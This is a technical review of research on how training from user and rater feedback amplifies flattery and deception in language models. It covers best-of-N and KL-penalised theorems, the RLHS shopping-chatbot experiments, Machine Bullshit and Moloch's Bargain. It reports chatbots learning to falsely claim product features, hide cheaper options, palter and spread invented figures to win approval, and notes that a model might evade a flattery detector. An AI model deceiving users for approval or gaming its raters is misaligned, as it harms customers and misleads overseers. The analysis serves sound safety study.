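$U(y)$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. A sampled answer $y$ is chosen if it outscores the other $N-1$ samples. It outscores each one with probability $U(y)$, and all of them with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. As $N$ grows, this probability approaches zero for all but the top-scored answers. The best-of-N theorem describes the sampling process exactly, whereas Theorem 1 describes an optimum that real training only approaches. The best-of-N proof assumes that samples never tie for the highest score. The illustrations here have many ties, so their best-of-N figures come from direct counting. In an experiment with best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues found that flattery rose or fell as the score gap predicted.

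*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) covers repeated imitation, which neither theorem does. The paper considers image generators such as Midjourney, which gives a user four pictures to pick from. The chosen pictures end up in the training data of later models. The paper assumes that the user picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and that the next model learns to reproduce the picks. If users choose among very many candidates, $t$ rounds of this have the same effect as KL-penalised training with $\beta=1/t$. Ten rounds would thus take the chatbot from 10% to 69% flattery, as $\beta=0.1$ did, even though the developer never specifies a reward or shows the model a bad example.

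With any fixed number of candidates above one, the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round until the model produces only the best-scored answers it could produce at the start. Answers that tie for the top keep their original proportions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changes one assumption by letting exposure to the model's output reshape what users like. The option with an early advantage then eventually takes over completely instead. Adding enough reference data in each round prevents this and leads to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

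Sampling and training also achieve similar gains for a given amount of drift from the starting model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that *Best-of-Poisson*, a variant of best-of-N that draws a random number of samples, nearly matches the exact KL-penalised solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, whatever the procedure, if scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from the starting model can raise the average true score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Learning from only $M$ comparisons imposes a second limit, which grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

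They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of the predicted shape fitted the results closely, both for best-of-N and for the exponential reweighting in Theorem 1. Their "true score" measures what the raters prefer. If the raters are users who can be gamed, the limit applies equally to approval won by flattery and approval won by good answers.

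### The same feedback can push both ways

A second invented example shows where the argument needs care. Half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user. A tenth of the flattering answers are skilful and score 0.9, while the rest are clumsy and score 0.3. Honest answers score 0.5.

| Procedure | Flattering answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.43 |
| KL-penalised training, $\beta=1$ | 47% | 0.45 |
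| Best-of-2 | 30% | 0.50 |
| KL-penalised training, $\beta=0.1$ | 85% | 0.83 |
| Best-of-32 | 81% | 0.82 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but mild optimisation reduces flattery and strong optimisation increases it. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 2 explains the mild case, where $\beta$ is large. There, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, so the change in flattery is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)/\beta$. Mild optimisation therefore increases flattery if flattering answers score higher on average than honest ones, and reduces it if they score lower (the mean-gap condition). In the table's example, flattering answers average 0.36, 0.14 below the honest ones.

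Under strong optimisation pressure, the averages no longer matter, because clumsy flattery disappears early and most of the flattery that remains is skilful. Further optimisation then favours the remaining flattery over honesty. Flattery returns to its starting rate of 50% at $\beta\approx0.21$ for KL-penalised training and between 13 and 14 samples for best-of-N.

Repeated imitation can first reduce flattery and then increase it in a single run. If a developer kept the top-scoring half of the answers each round, flattery would go from 50% to 10%, then to 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. Anyone who checked only after the first round would think the feedback discouraged flattery.

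Stronger optimisation can also reduce agreement. In a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score very high, so optimisation favours agreement when it is mild and correction when it is strong. In the exact solution, only the average score is certain to rise with optimisation pressure. Its rate of increase equals the variance of the scores, which is never negative.

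This also complicates Shapira and colleagues' proposed correction. To keep flattery from rising above its starting rate, they subtract a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of each flattering answer, or nothing if that is negative. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the first illustration the penalty is 0.3, exactly the advantage flattery had. In the second it is zero at $\beta=1$ and about 0.17 at $\beta=0.1$, so a penalty that is large enough at one optimisation pressure can be too small at a higher one. The correction also requires a detector that recognises flattery reliably, and a model under optimisation pressure might learn to evade it.

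When the scores come from a reward model, the top of the score distribution also matters because very high scores may be errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score into true usefulness plus an error. They find that whether a KL penalty protects usefulness depends on how rare extreme errors are. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and becoming no more useful. It does this by giving extremely overrated answers slightly more often. If error and usefulness are both light-tailed and independent, lowering the KL weight raises usefulness without limit. They find the same pattern when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only answers above a high score. The two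 public reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

Thumbs up and thumbs down are bounded scores, so using them directly as the reward rules out the catastrophic failure caused by heavy-tailed errors. That does little to prevent feedback gaming. The reassuring result requires errors to be independent of usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. A false booking confirmation violates this requirement, because hiding the failure both earns the high score and makes the message useless to the customer.

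### How rater bias enters the learned reward

With thumbs up and down, the mean gap is the difference between two approval rates. Paired comparisons need another step, because the reward model has to turn choices into scores. Shapira and colleagues consider all "mixed pairs", in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds over the pairs to get $B$.

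If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. Averaging over mixed pairs then shows that $B$ equals the difference in average scores. It follows that a reward model that has learned perfectly from unlimited data scores agreement higher on average exactly when $B$ is positive (Theorem 4), so the training adds no bias of its own.

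However, agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than correction. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the comparisons, but $B$ is about $-0.09$ because the few large losses lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it.

Real preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry at all. Theorem 5 covers this case with a margin for error:

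$$\text{mean gap}\;\ge\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and $\delta=0.1$, the bias $B$ has to exceed 0.22 to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. If agreement is equally likely to win every mixed pair, a bias of 0.22 means it wins about 56% of the time. Below that threshold, the reward may not favour agreement, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case where $B$ is positive but the mean gap is negative.

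They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, as with user feedback, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer to see it confirmed.

### What people actually reward

Early evidence supports the premise that harmful answers sometimes score higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that the preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies above baseline truthful ones 95% of the time. Sycophantic replies usually scored below more helpful truthful ones, but they still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the helpful truthful replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

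Newer measurements suggest that the average preference for agreeable replies is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of crowdworker judgements), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public compare chatbots) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment (which covers annotators in five countries). In all three, a tie in agreeableness was the most common outcome.

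Part of this preference is harmless, because people also liked agreement when the user was right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is a failure, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and $-2.3$ in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ordinary user feedback, so the contrast fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts. But the collections also differ in prompts, models and instructions to raters.

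Shapira and colleagues measured reward models instead of people and got a similarly mixed result. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Some of the difference in scores may reflect tone, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer.

Strong optimisation favours harmful answers if they score at the very top, while weak optimisation favours them only if they score higher on average. There is good evidence that some harmful answers outscore the honest ones for some prompts, but the evidence for a higher average score is patchy. A small average preference across a whole collection of prompts may also hide a large one among a particular group of users, which matters because a model can learn separate behaviour for separate prompts. None of these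 measurements covers lies that the rater cannot detect, such as the false booking confirmations. The preference for those could be much stronger, since the rater sees only the good news.

### Answers the model rarely gives

Shapira and colleagues write that amplification practically vanishes when the starting model almost never flatters, because the change in flattery contains the factor $p_1p_0$. This is true at moderate optimisation pressure, but their formula for the odds shows that any positive starting rate of flattery can grow large if $\beta$ is small enough. The table shows how much optimisation is needed to make flattery common, assuming unlimited samples and the scores from the first illustration, 0.8 for flattery and 0.5 for honesty.

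| Flattery at the start | $\beta$ at which it reaches 50% | $N$ at which best-of-N reaches 50% | Rounds of copying the top sixteenth to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.137 | 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 69 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.043 | 693 | 3 |
| One in a million | 0.022 | 693,147 | 5 |

Rarity is a serious obstacle for best-of-N, because the number of samples needed grows in proportion to it. For the KL-penalised optimum and repeated imitation, the difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

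If the starting model never gives a certain kind of answer, none of these methods can make that kind more common, because they only reweight answers the model can already give. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes this in terms of coverage, meaning that the starting model must put enough probability on high-scoring answers for an optimised policy to reach them. In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some small probability, but a training run of limited length may never sample the rarest ones.

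The formulas treat each answer separately, but in real training, a neural network that learns one reply also becomes more likely to write similar ones. This could gradually lead it to answers whose starting rate was practically zero. It may have happened with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which became harmful despite the veto.

### Methods that do not fit the theorems

Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. PPO is designed to approximate that optimum if it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. If the developer stops training early, the result may lie in the weak-pressure range, where average scores determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. A reward model trained on few comparisons may also miss a real but rare preference for flattery.

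GRPO has a different optimum because it divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that, without clipping and with very large groups, each GRPO step sets an answer's probability to its starting probability times $e^{a/\beta}$, normalised, where $a$ is the standardised score. GRPO therefore still favours above-average answers, but with a different strength. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), dividing by the spread has the same effect as multiplying the KL weight by it. In the first illustration the initial spread is 0.09, so a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 starts out acting like 0.009. Lowering the score for flattery from 0.80 to 0.51 would make no difference, because the standardised scores would stay the same.

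Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed GRPO amplifying a preference for agreement, although the scores came from an AI judge rather than users. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy, then trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher with the emphasising instructions after 10 steps, and 2.95 points higher after 1,000. The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest, and for 20 randomly chosen values it went in both directions.

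DPO is further from the idealised picture because of preference displacement, in which even preferred answers lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) considers this benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. The loss can persist through training. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the next three. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a derivation suggesting that the lost probability goes mainly to other answers that were already likely.

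Methods that push a model in the right direction may stop well short of the optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that most leading preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have done much better, and the paper's explanation is that DPO is bad at correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. Training can have affected even a model that scores low on this test, since a lie can become twenty times as likely and still be less likely than the truth.

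None of these theorems covers KTO either, because its loss flattens far from the reference point and so does not simply reweight answers by their scores. The evidence that KTO taught the model to manipulate is experimental, and finding out whether PPO or DPO does the same under equal conditions would also take experiments.

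## PPO against DPO: the same advice task, two methods and two kinds of feedback

Williams and colleagues compared KTO with expert iteration in about one sentence. A better test would give two unlike methods the same task and the same raters. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *RLHS*. They trained advice chatbots with PPO, which samples fresh answers and scores them with a reward model, and with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of judged pairs. They also varied whether the customer judged the chatbot straight after the conversation or only after learning how the purchase turned out. The second condition gave the paper its name, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

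### A chatbot that knows more than its customer

In the main task, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a shop offers three products. The customer cannot see their features or, in some scenarios, their prices. The chatbot's prompt lists this information, although some entries read "not specified". After the conversation, the customer buys one product or nothing.

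Liang and colleagues built the products from ten types with eight attributes each. Every attribute has a desirable, an undesirable and an unspecified version, which makes $3^8=6{,}561$ possible descriptions per type. The restaurant task uses the same scheme for ten cuisines, with attributes such as the freshness of the pasta, and the course task uses it for ten subjects, with attributes such as certification and career support.

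The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. To produce training data, this simulated customer visited two stores with the same options, talked to a chatbot in each, and rated which store's service was more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They used a further 1,200 scenarios for testing.

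In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the raters' instructions specified a taste for flattery or a dislike of errors. The shopping customer's prompt includes no preference for good news, and the rating scale for the final evaluation gives its lowest mark to misleading or incorrect information. But the customer cannot check what the chatbot tells him, so a false "yes, it has 8K" looks like better service than an honest "none of these do". He therefore rewards deception only because he lacks information, which makes the shopping task a more natural test of whether user feedback rewards deception.

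To measure what the customer really gained, Liang and colleagues define true utility as

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if he buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature}\\ 1 & \text{if it has the feature and price is no concern}\\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the feature and he wants the lowest price}\end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{paid}}$ is the price he paid and $p_{\min}$ the price of the cheapest product with the feature. The customer also rates his satisfaction from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to run from −1 to 1. Subtracting utility from the rating shows how far the customer's opinion of the service exceeds what it did for him.

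### Ratings given before the outcome is known

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. This happened with PPO and with DPO, and for both chatbots. The figures that allow a comparison of methods come from Llama-2-7B on the shopping task:

| Method | When the customer gave feedback in training | Rating | True utility | Rating minus utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
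| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| PPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| SimPO | After learning about the purchase | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

With immediate feedback, both methods left the average customer worse off than if he had bought nothing. One can work out from the definition of utility that between 71% and 86% of the PPO chatbot's customers, and between 51% and 76% of the DPO chatbot's, bought a product without the feature they needed. Yet the ratings were close to the maximum, at 4.94 for PPO and 4.90 for DPO on the original five-point scale.

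In one test conversation, a customer asks a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B chatbot for the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Of the three sets in the chatbot's prompt, two can play 3D films, and 3D support is unspecified for the cheapest, which costs $953. The chatbot replies that all three can play 3D films, and the customer buys the cheapest.

PPO had significantly lower true utility than DPO ($p=1.1\times10^{-4}$) and a significantly wider gap between rating and utility ($p=6.7\times10^{-5}$). These two results are nearly the same finding, because the ratings differ by only 0.02 and almost all of the difference in the gap comes from utility. The tests show that the trained models differ by more than evaluation noise, but if each model came from a single training run, a second run could have given a somewhat different result.

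Liang and colleagues found that SimPO's misalignment gap with immediate feedback was smaller than PPO's ($p=8.2\times10^{-5}$), and that delayed feedback reduced it significantly ($p=5\times10^{-56}$). So immediate feedback produced a gap with SimPO as well, somewhere between 0.21 and 1.68. SimPO did not do worst of the three methods, though one might have expected it to, since nothing in its loss ties the model to its starting point. Liang and colleagues report no test of SimPO against DPO.

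### Feedback after the purchase

With the second kind of feedback, the simulated customer has the same conversation but judges it later. He makes a purchase, learns whether the product has the feature he needed, and then says which store served him better. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because he learns nothing about the products he did not buy. In a version called oracle hindsight, he receives full information about all the products.

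They give a theoretical reason why this should help. Let $\Delta U$ be the true difference in utility between two chatbots, and $\Delta U_N$ the difference as it appears after $N$ steps of consequences. Then

$$\big|\Delta U_N-\Delta U\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later consequences. The possible error shrinks exponentially as the customer sees more of what follows. The proof assumes that he judges past consequences correctly, which is much easier than predicting them, and a chatbot can influence predictions. For a television, one step is nearly enough.

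This means the customer knows more when he judges a conversation, but he still judges each one only once. It therefore does not lengthen the horizon, unlike the two-turn settings in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Delayed feedback made utility positive under all three methods. Ratings fell to between 0.35 and 0.41, as expected when a chatbot sometimes has to disappoint people. *RLHS* (2026), the version published in the findings of a computational linguistics conference, reports that hindsight substantially improved alignment in all three tasks, with both PPO and DPO. With hindsight feedback, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the consequences were simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model, Llama-2-7B, instead of the 70-billion-parameter model.

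Partial hindsight leaves some room for deception. One customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and would like the cheapest. The chatbot has information confirming that a $950 machine and a $770 machine both have them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells him that only the $950 machine qualifies, and he buys it. He finds that the racks adjust, so he has no reason to complain, although he has overpaid by $180 and his utility is 0.81. The feedback now penalises lies about the product he buys, but not hiding a better one.

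### How much is due to the feedback

Liang and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors on an outcome. They report one figure from it, $p=3.1\times10^{-116}$, for the effect of hindsight on the gap between rating and utility. This p-value measures how unlikely a result this strong would be if hindsight had no effect. It does not show how much of the gap is due to the feedback and how much to the method.

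Moving from immediate to delayed feedback shrank the gap by 1.37 on average, while moving from PPO to DPO shrank it by 0.14. In a rough split of the variation among the four PPO and DPO averages, like that in an analysis of variance, the feedback accounts for about 99% of the variation in the gap and the method for about 1%. For true utility, the feedback accounts for 97%, and the remaining 3% divides equally between the method and the interaction (how much the method's effect depends on the feedback).

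These percentages describe this experiment and could differ in others. The two kinds of feedback differed about as much as they could, since the customer either did or did not learn the one fact he cared about, whereas the two methods shared an objective and were each run at one setting. Optimisation's share could have been much larger in a comparison of light and very heavy PPO training.

The interaction between method and feedback timing is the more useful result. The choice of method changed true utility by 0.20 when customers judged the chatbot immediately, but made no difference when they judged it after the purchase. A difference of 0.20 is small compared with the effect of the feedback, but large for the customers. It is equivalent to 20 more customers in every hundred buying the wrong product instead of buying nothing, or 10 more buying the wrong product instead of the right one.

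### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each was given one of ten shopping scenarios with a stated requirement and chose what to ask a chatbot, which gave pre-generated replies. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Both models were trained with DPO, so the human study cannot be used to compare DPO with PPO.

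| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the purchase | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The model trained on immediate feedback harmed real people as it had harmed simulated ones. It made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, while the other model made none. But the satisfaction ratings in the first row of the table don't fit well with the rest of the experiment, because they hardly rewarded deception. With about 100 people per group, a difference of 0.05 is well within the noise, so people who had just been misled were about as satisfied as people who had been told the truth. The ratings therefore gave no sign of the deception.

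Training on average ratings from these shoppers might therefore have given a model little incentive to lie, but the actual training used comparisons between stores, which can reveal preferences that separate ratings miss. In another study, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority chose the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in every pair. That is encouraging, but ten pairs are few, and a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. The pairs were also a random sample of the training scenarios, so some may not have contrasted a lie with the truth.

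### What happened to the truth

The same group returned to these models to find out what kind of falsehood they had learned. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. In the shopping scenarios, they varied whether the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the matter open. A language model then classified the chatbot's claims.

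| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown. Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 21 when the truth was unknown and by about 16 when the product lacked the feature. The difference is statistically significant, but the two multipliers are close, as the theory of KL-penalised training predicts. The customer cannot tell the two situations apart, so a "yes" should earn about the same extra approval in both, and training should multiply the odds by about the same amount. Most of the difference in the final rates would then come from different starting rates.

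The chatbot does not seem to have lost the relevant information. When the researchers asked it the same questions in multiple-choice form, the probabilities it assigned to the answers had not deteriorated as much. Their Bullshit Index measures how closely the chatbot's claims follow these probabilities. It is 0 when the claims follow them perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

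The form of the deception also changed, with paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) and claims without evidence both becoming much more frequent. Before training, a paltering reply was associated with 0.49 less utility for the customer, holding the other forms constant. After training, it was associated with 0.89 less, making it the most harmful of the four forms studied. These labels are weaker evidence than the claims about product features, because people applying the same labels agreed with each other only slightly more than chance.

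Some of the damage spread beyond shopping. On 2,400 new scenarios with other kinds of assistant, each of the four forms rose by 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task. In the earlier *RLHS* experiments, Liang and colleagues found a similar effect on a public test of whether a model can recognise made-up content in an answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, no better than guessing, after training on immediate feedback, and was 58% after training with hindsight.

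The main results of *Machine Bullshit* do not separate PPO from DPO. If they did, the odds of a false claim before and after training would be a better way to compare the methods than satisfaction ratings that are already close to their maximum.

### Why PPO may have done worse

PPO and DPO share an objective, so in theory they would arrive at the same policy given the same $\beta$, unlimited data and complete training. PPO's worse result must therefore come from some departure from these conditions.

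One possible explanation for the difference is that PPO trains on fresh samples. As confident claims become common in those samples, PPO can reward even more confident ones, while DPO's comparisons stay the same. However, fresh samples weren't necessary for the model to learn to lie. If the starting model falsely claims a feature in 21% of the cases where the truth is unknown, and the chatbots in the two stores answer independently, about a third of the comparisons in those cases pair a false claim with a more honest reply, which gives DPO many lies to learn from. Fresh samples could still have helped PPO make the lies more persuasive.

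The reward model could also explain PPO's extra harm, since neither DPO nor SimPO has a separate one. It might have learned to overrate any reply that promises the feature, and PPO would then have exploited that error. Over-optimisation of this kind normally lowers the raters' own approval, but the simulated customers rated the PPO chatbot slightly higher than the DPO one. The extra harm therefore looks more like feedback gaming than an exploited reward-model error, although ratings so near the ceiling cannot rule out a mixture of the two.

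The best explanation may be that PPO simply moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did. Liang and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, with both methods, but they do not report $\beta$, the number of training steps or the final KL divergence for either. We therefore cannot check whether the two methods applied the same optimisation pressure, and a small mismatch would be enough to explain the difference in results. For products that lack the feature, the rate of false claims rose from 12% to 68%. If all false claims earned one score and all other replies another, then under the exact solution a $\beta$ only 20% smaller would have raised the rate to 81%. Those 13 extra points are about as large as the difference between PPO and DPO.

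The results with hindsight count against this explanation. If PPO had applied more optimisation pressure in every run, it should also have gained more from the better feedback, but both methods ended at a utility of 0.18. PPO's ratings were slightly higher (0.41 against 0.35), so the extra pressure may have taught the model to please customers in ways they could not check with partial hindsight, as in the dishwasher example.

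To settle the matter, the researchers could train PPO and DPO at several values of $\beta$ and compare true utility at equal KL divergence from the starting model. If both methods then gave the same utility, the reported difference would be due to optimisation pressure. If PPO still did worse, they could run DPO in rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers each time. This would give DPO fresh samples without a separate reward model, and show whether the fresh samples or the reward model had made PPO more harmful.

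## Rejection fine-tuning against text feedback: models competing for an audience

PPO and DPO are both derived from the KL-penalised objective. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) compared two methods that have no KL term, using more market-like feedback in which an audience reads two competing messages and picks one. Both methods made the messages more popular and usually more harmful. El and Zou call this trade-off Moloch's Bargain, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that ends in a race to the bottom.

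### Three tasks and an audience of film characters

In each task, a model receives a real text and writes a short message based on it:

- In sales, it turns an Amazon description of an electronics product into a one-paragraph pitch.
- In elections, it turns the biography of a candidate for the US Congress into a campaign statement.
- In social media, it turns a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail into a post meant to get as many likes as possible.

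Each task has 1,024 texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions require the model to stay faithful to the source, so inventing a detail violates them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays an audience of 20 personas from *PRODIGy* (2023), a dataset of film character profiles. The shoppers and voters therefore include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona reads two messages, writes down what it thinks of them and chooses one. Its instructions, unlike the raters' prompts in Williams and colleagues' experiment, don't favour exaggeration or invented facts. But the personas see only the messages, not the source texts, so they can't check claims, just like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study.

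### Learning from the choice, or also from the reasons

For each source text $a$, the untrained model writes two messages, $m_1$ and $m_2$, each preceded by private reasoning. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message $m_y$ that most personas chose and the reasoning that preceded it, using the usual loss $L_{\mathrm{RFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(m_y\mid a)\big]$.

El and Zou's own method, text feedback, adds a second task. The model also learns to predict the comments $t_1,\dots,t_k$ that the $k=20$ personas wrote about the two messages:

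$$L_{\mathrm{TFB}}=L_{\mathrm{RFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1. A vote applies to a whole message, while a comment can point to the phrase that won the reader over. El and Zou hoped that a model able to predict such comments would write better messages. Any benefit has to come through the parameters that predicting comments and writing messages share, because the added term does not itself make popular messages more likely. Text feedback also makes some use of the losing message, because the comments cover both messages.

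El and Zou applied both methods to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using LoRA for one pass through the data. Rejection fine-tuning used 1,024 winning messages in batches of 16, which amounts to only 64 updates.

### How often the messages were harmful

GPT-4o then checked the test messages with a separate question, or probe, for each harmful behaviour. The misrepresentation probe uses wording from US consumer law to test whether a pitch involves unfair or deceptive commercial conduct. The populism probe covers charged phrases such as "take back", and the unsafe-encouragement probe covers messages that promote dangerous or illegal acts. A message counts as disinformation only if it contains a number that is not in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. This definition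 excludes invented quotations without numbers but includes correct figures that the model added from memory.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
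| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
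| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose under both methods in nine of the ten rows. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both. Most of the rises are small in absolute terms. Even the 188.6% increase in the abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* is from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, and Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation is about five more pitches.

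With rates this low, the probes' errors matter. El and Zou compared 20 verdicts per probe with human judgement, and they matched on 18 for four of the probes and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That agreement is good, but 20 messages are too few to detect whether a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and an error that small could account for all the unsafe encouragement found in Llama before training. El and Zou also ran each probe three times and report the standard deviation, which measures how consistent GPT-4o is but not how much the results would change with newly sampled messages or a second training run.

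### Did the better method do more harm?

El and Zou find that the two methods have similar average effects on harm, though the effects vary by model and task. Across the ten rows of the table, rejection fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful messages by an average of 0.95 percentage points and text feedback by 1.02. The average relative increases differ more, at 29% and 34%, but nearly all of that gap comes from disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts.

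Text feedback was slightly better than rejection fine-tuning at winning over the audience. El and Zou pit each trained model against its untrained version and measure how many percentage points its win rate is above 50%. Averaged over the two models, rejection fine-tuning gained 3.2 points in sales, 3.3 in elections and 4.1 on social media, while text feedback gained 3.2, 4.0 and 5.0.

They argue that text feedback's larger gains came with steeper increases in harm, and report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases. But each case contains only three models: the untrained one and the two trained versions. If both trained versions are more popular and more harmful than the untrained one, the correlation will tend to be high whichever of them did better. Between the two trained versions, the one that won more contests produced more harm in five of the ten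 cases, less in four, and the same amount in one. In sales, Qwen gained only 0.08 points from rejection fine-tuning, so it misrepresented more but won almost no extra customers.

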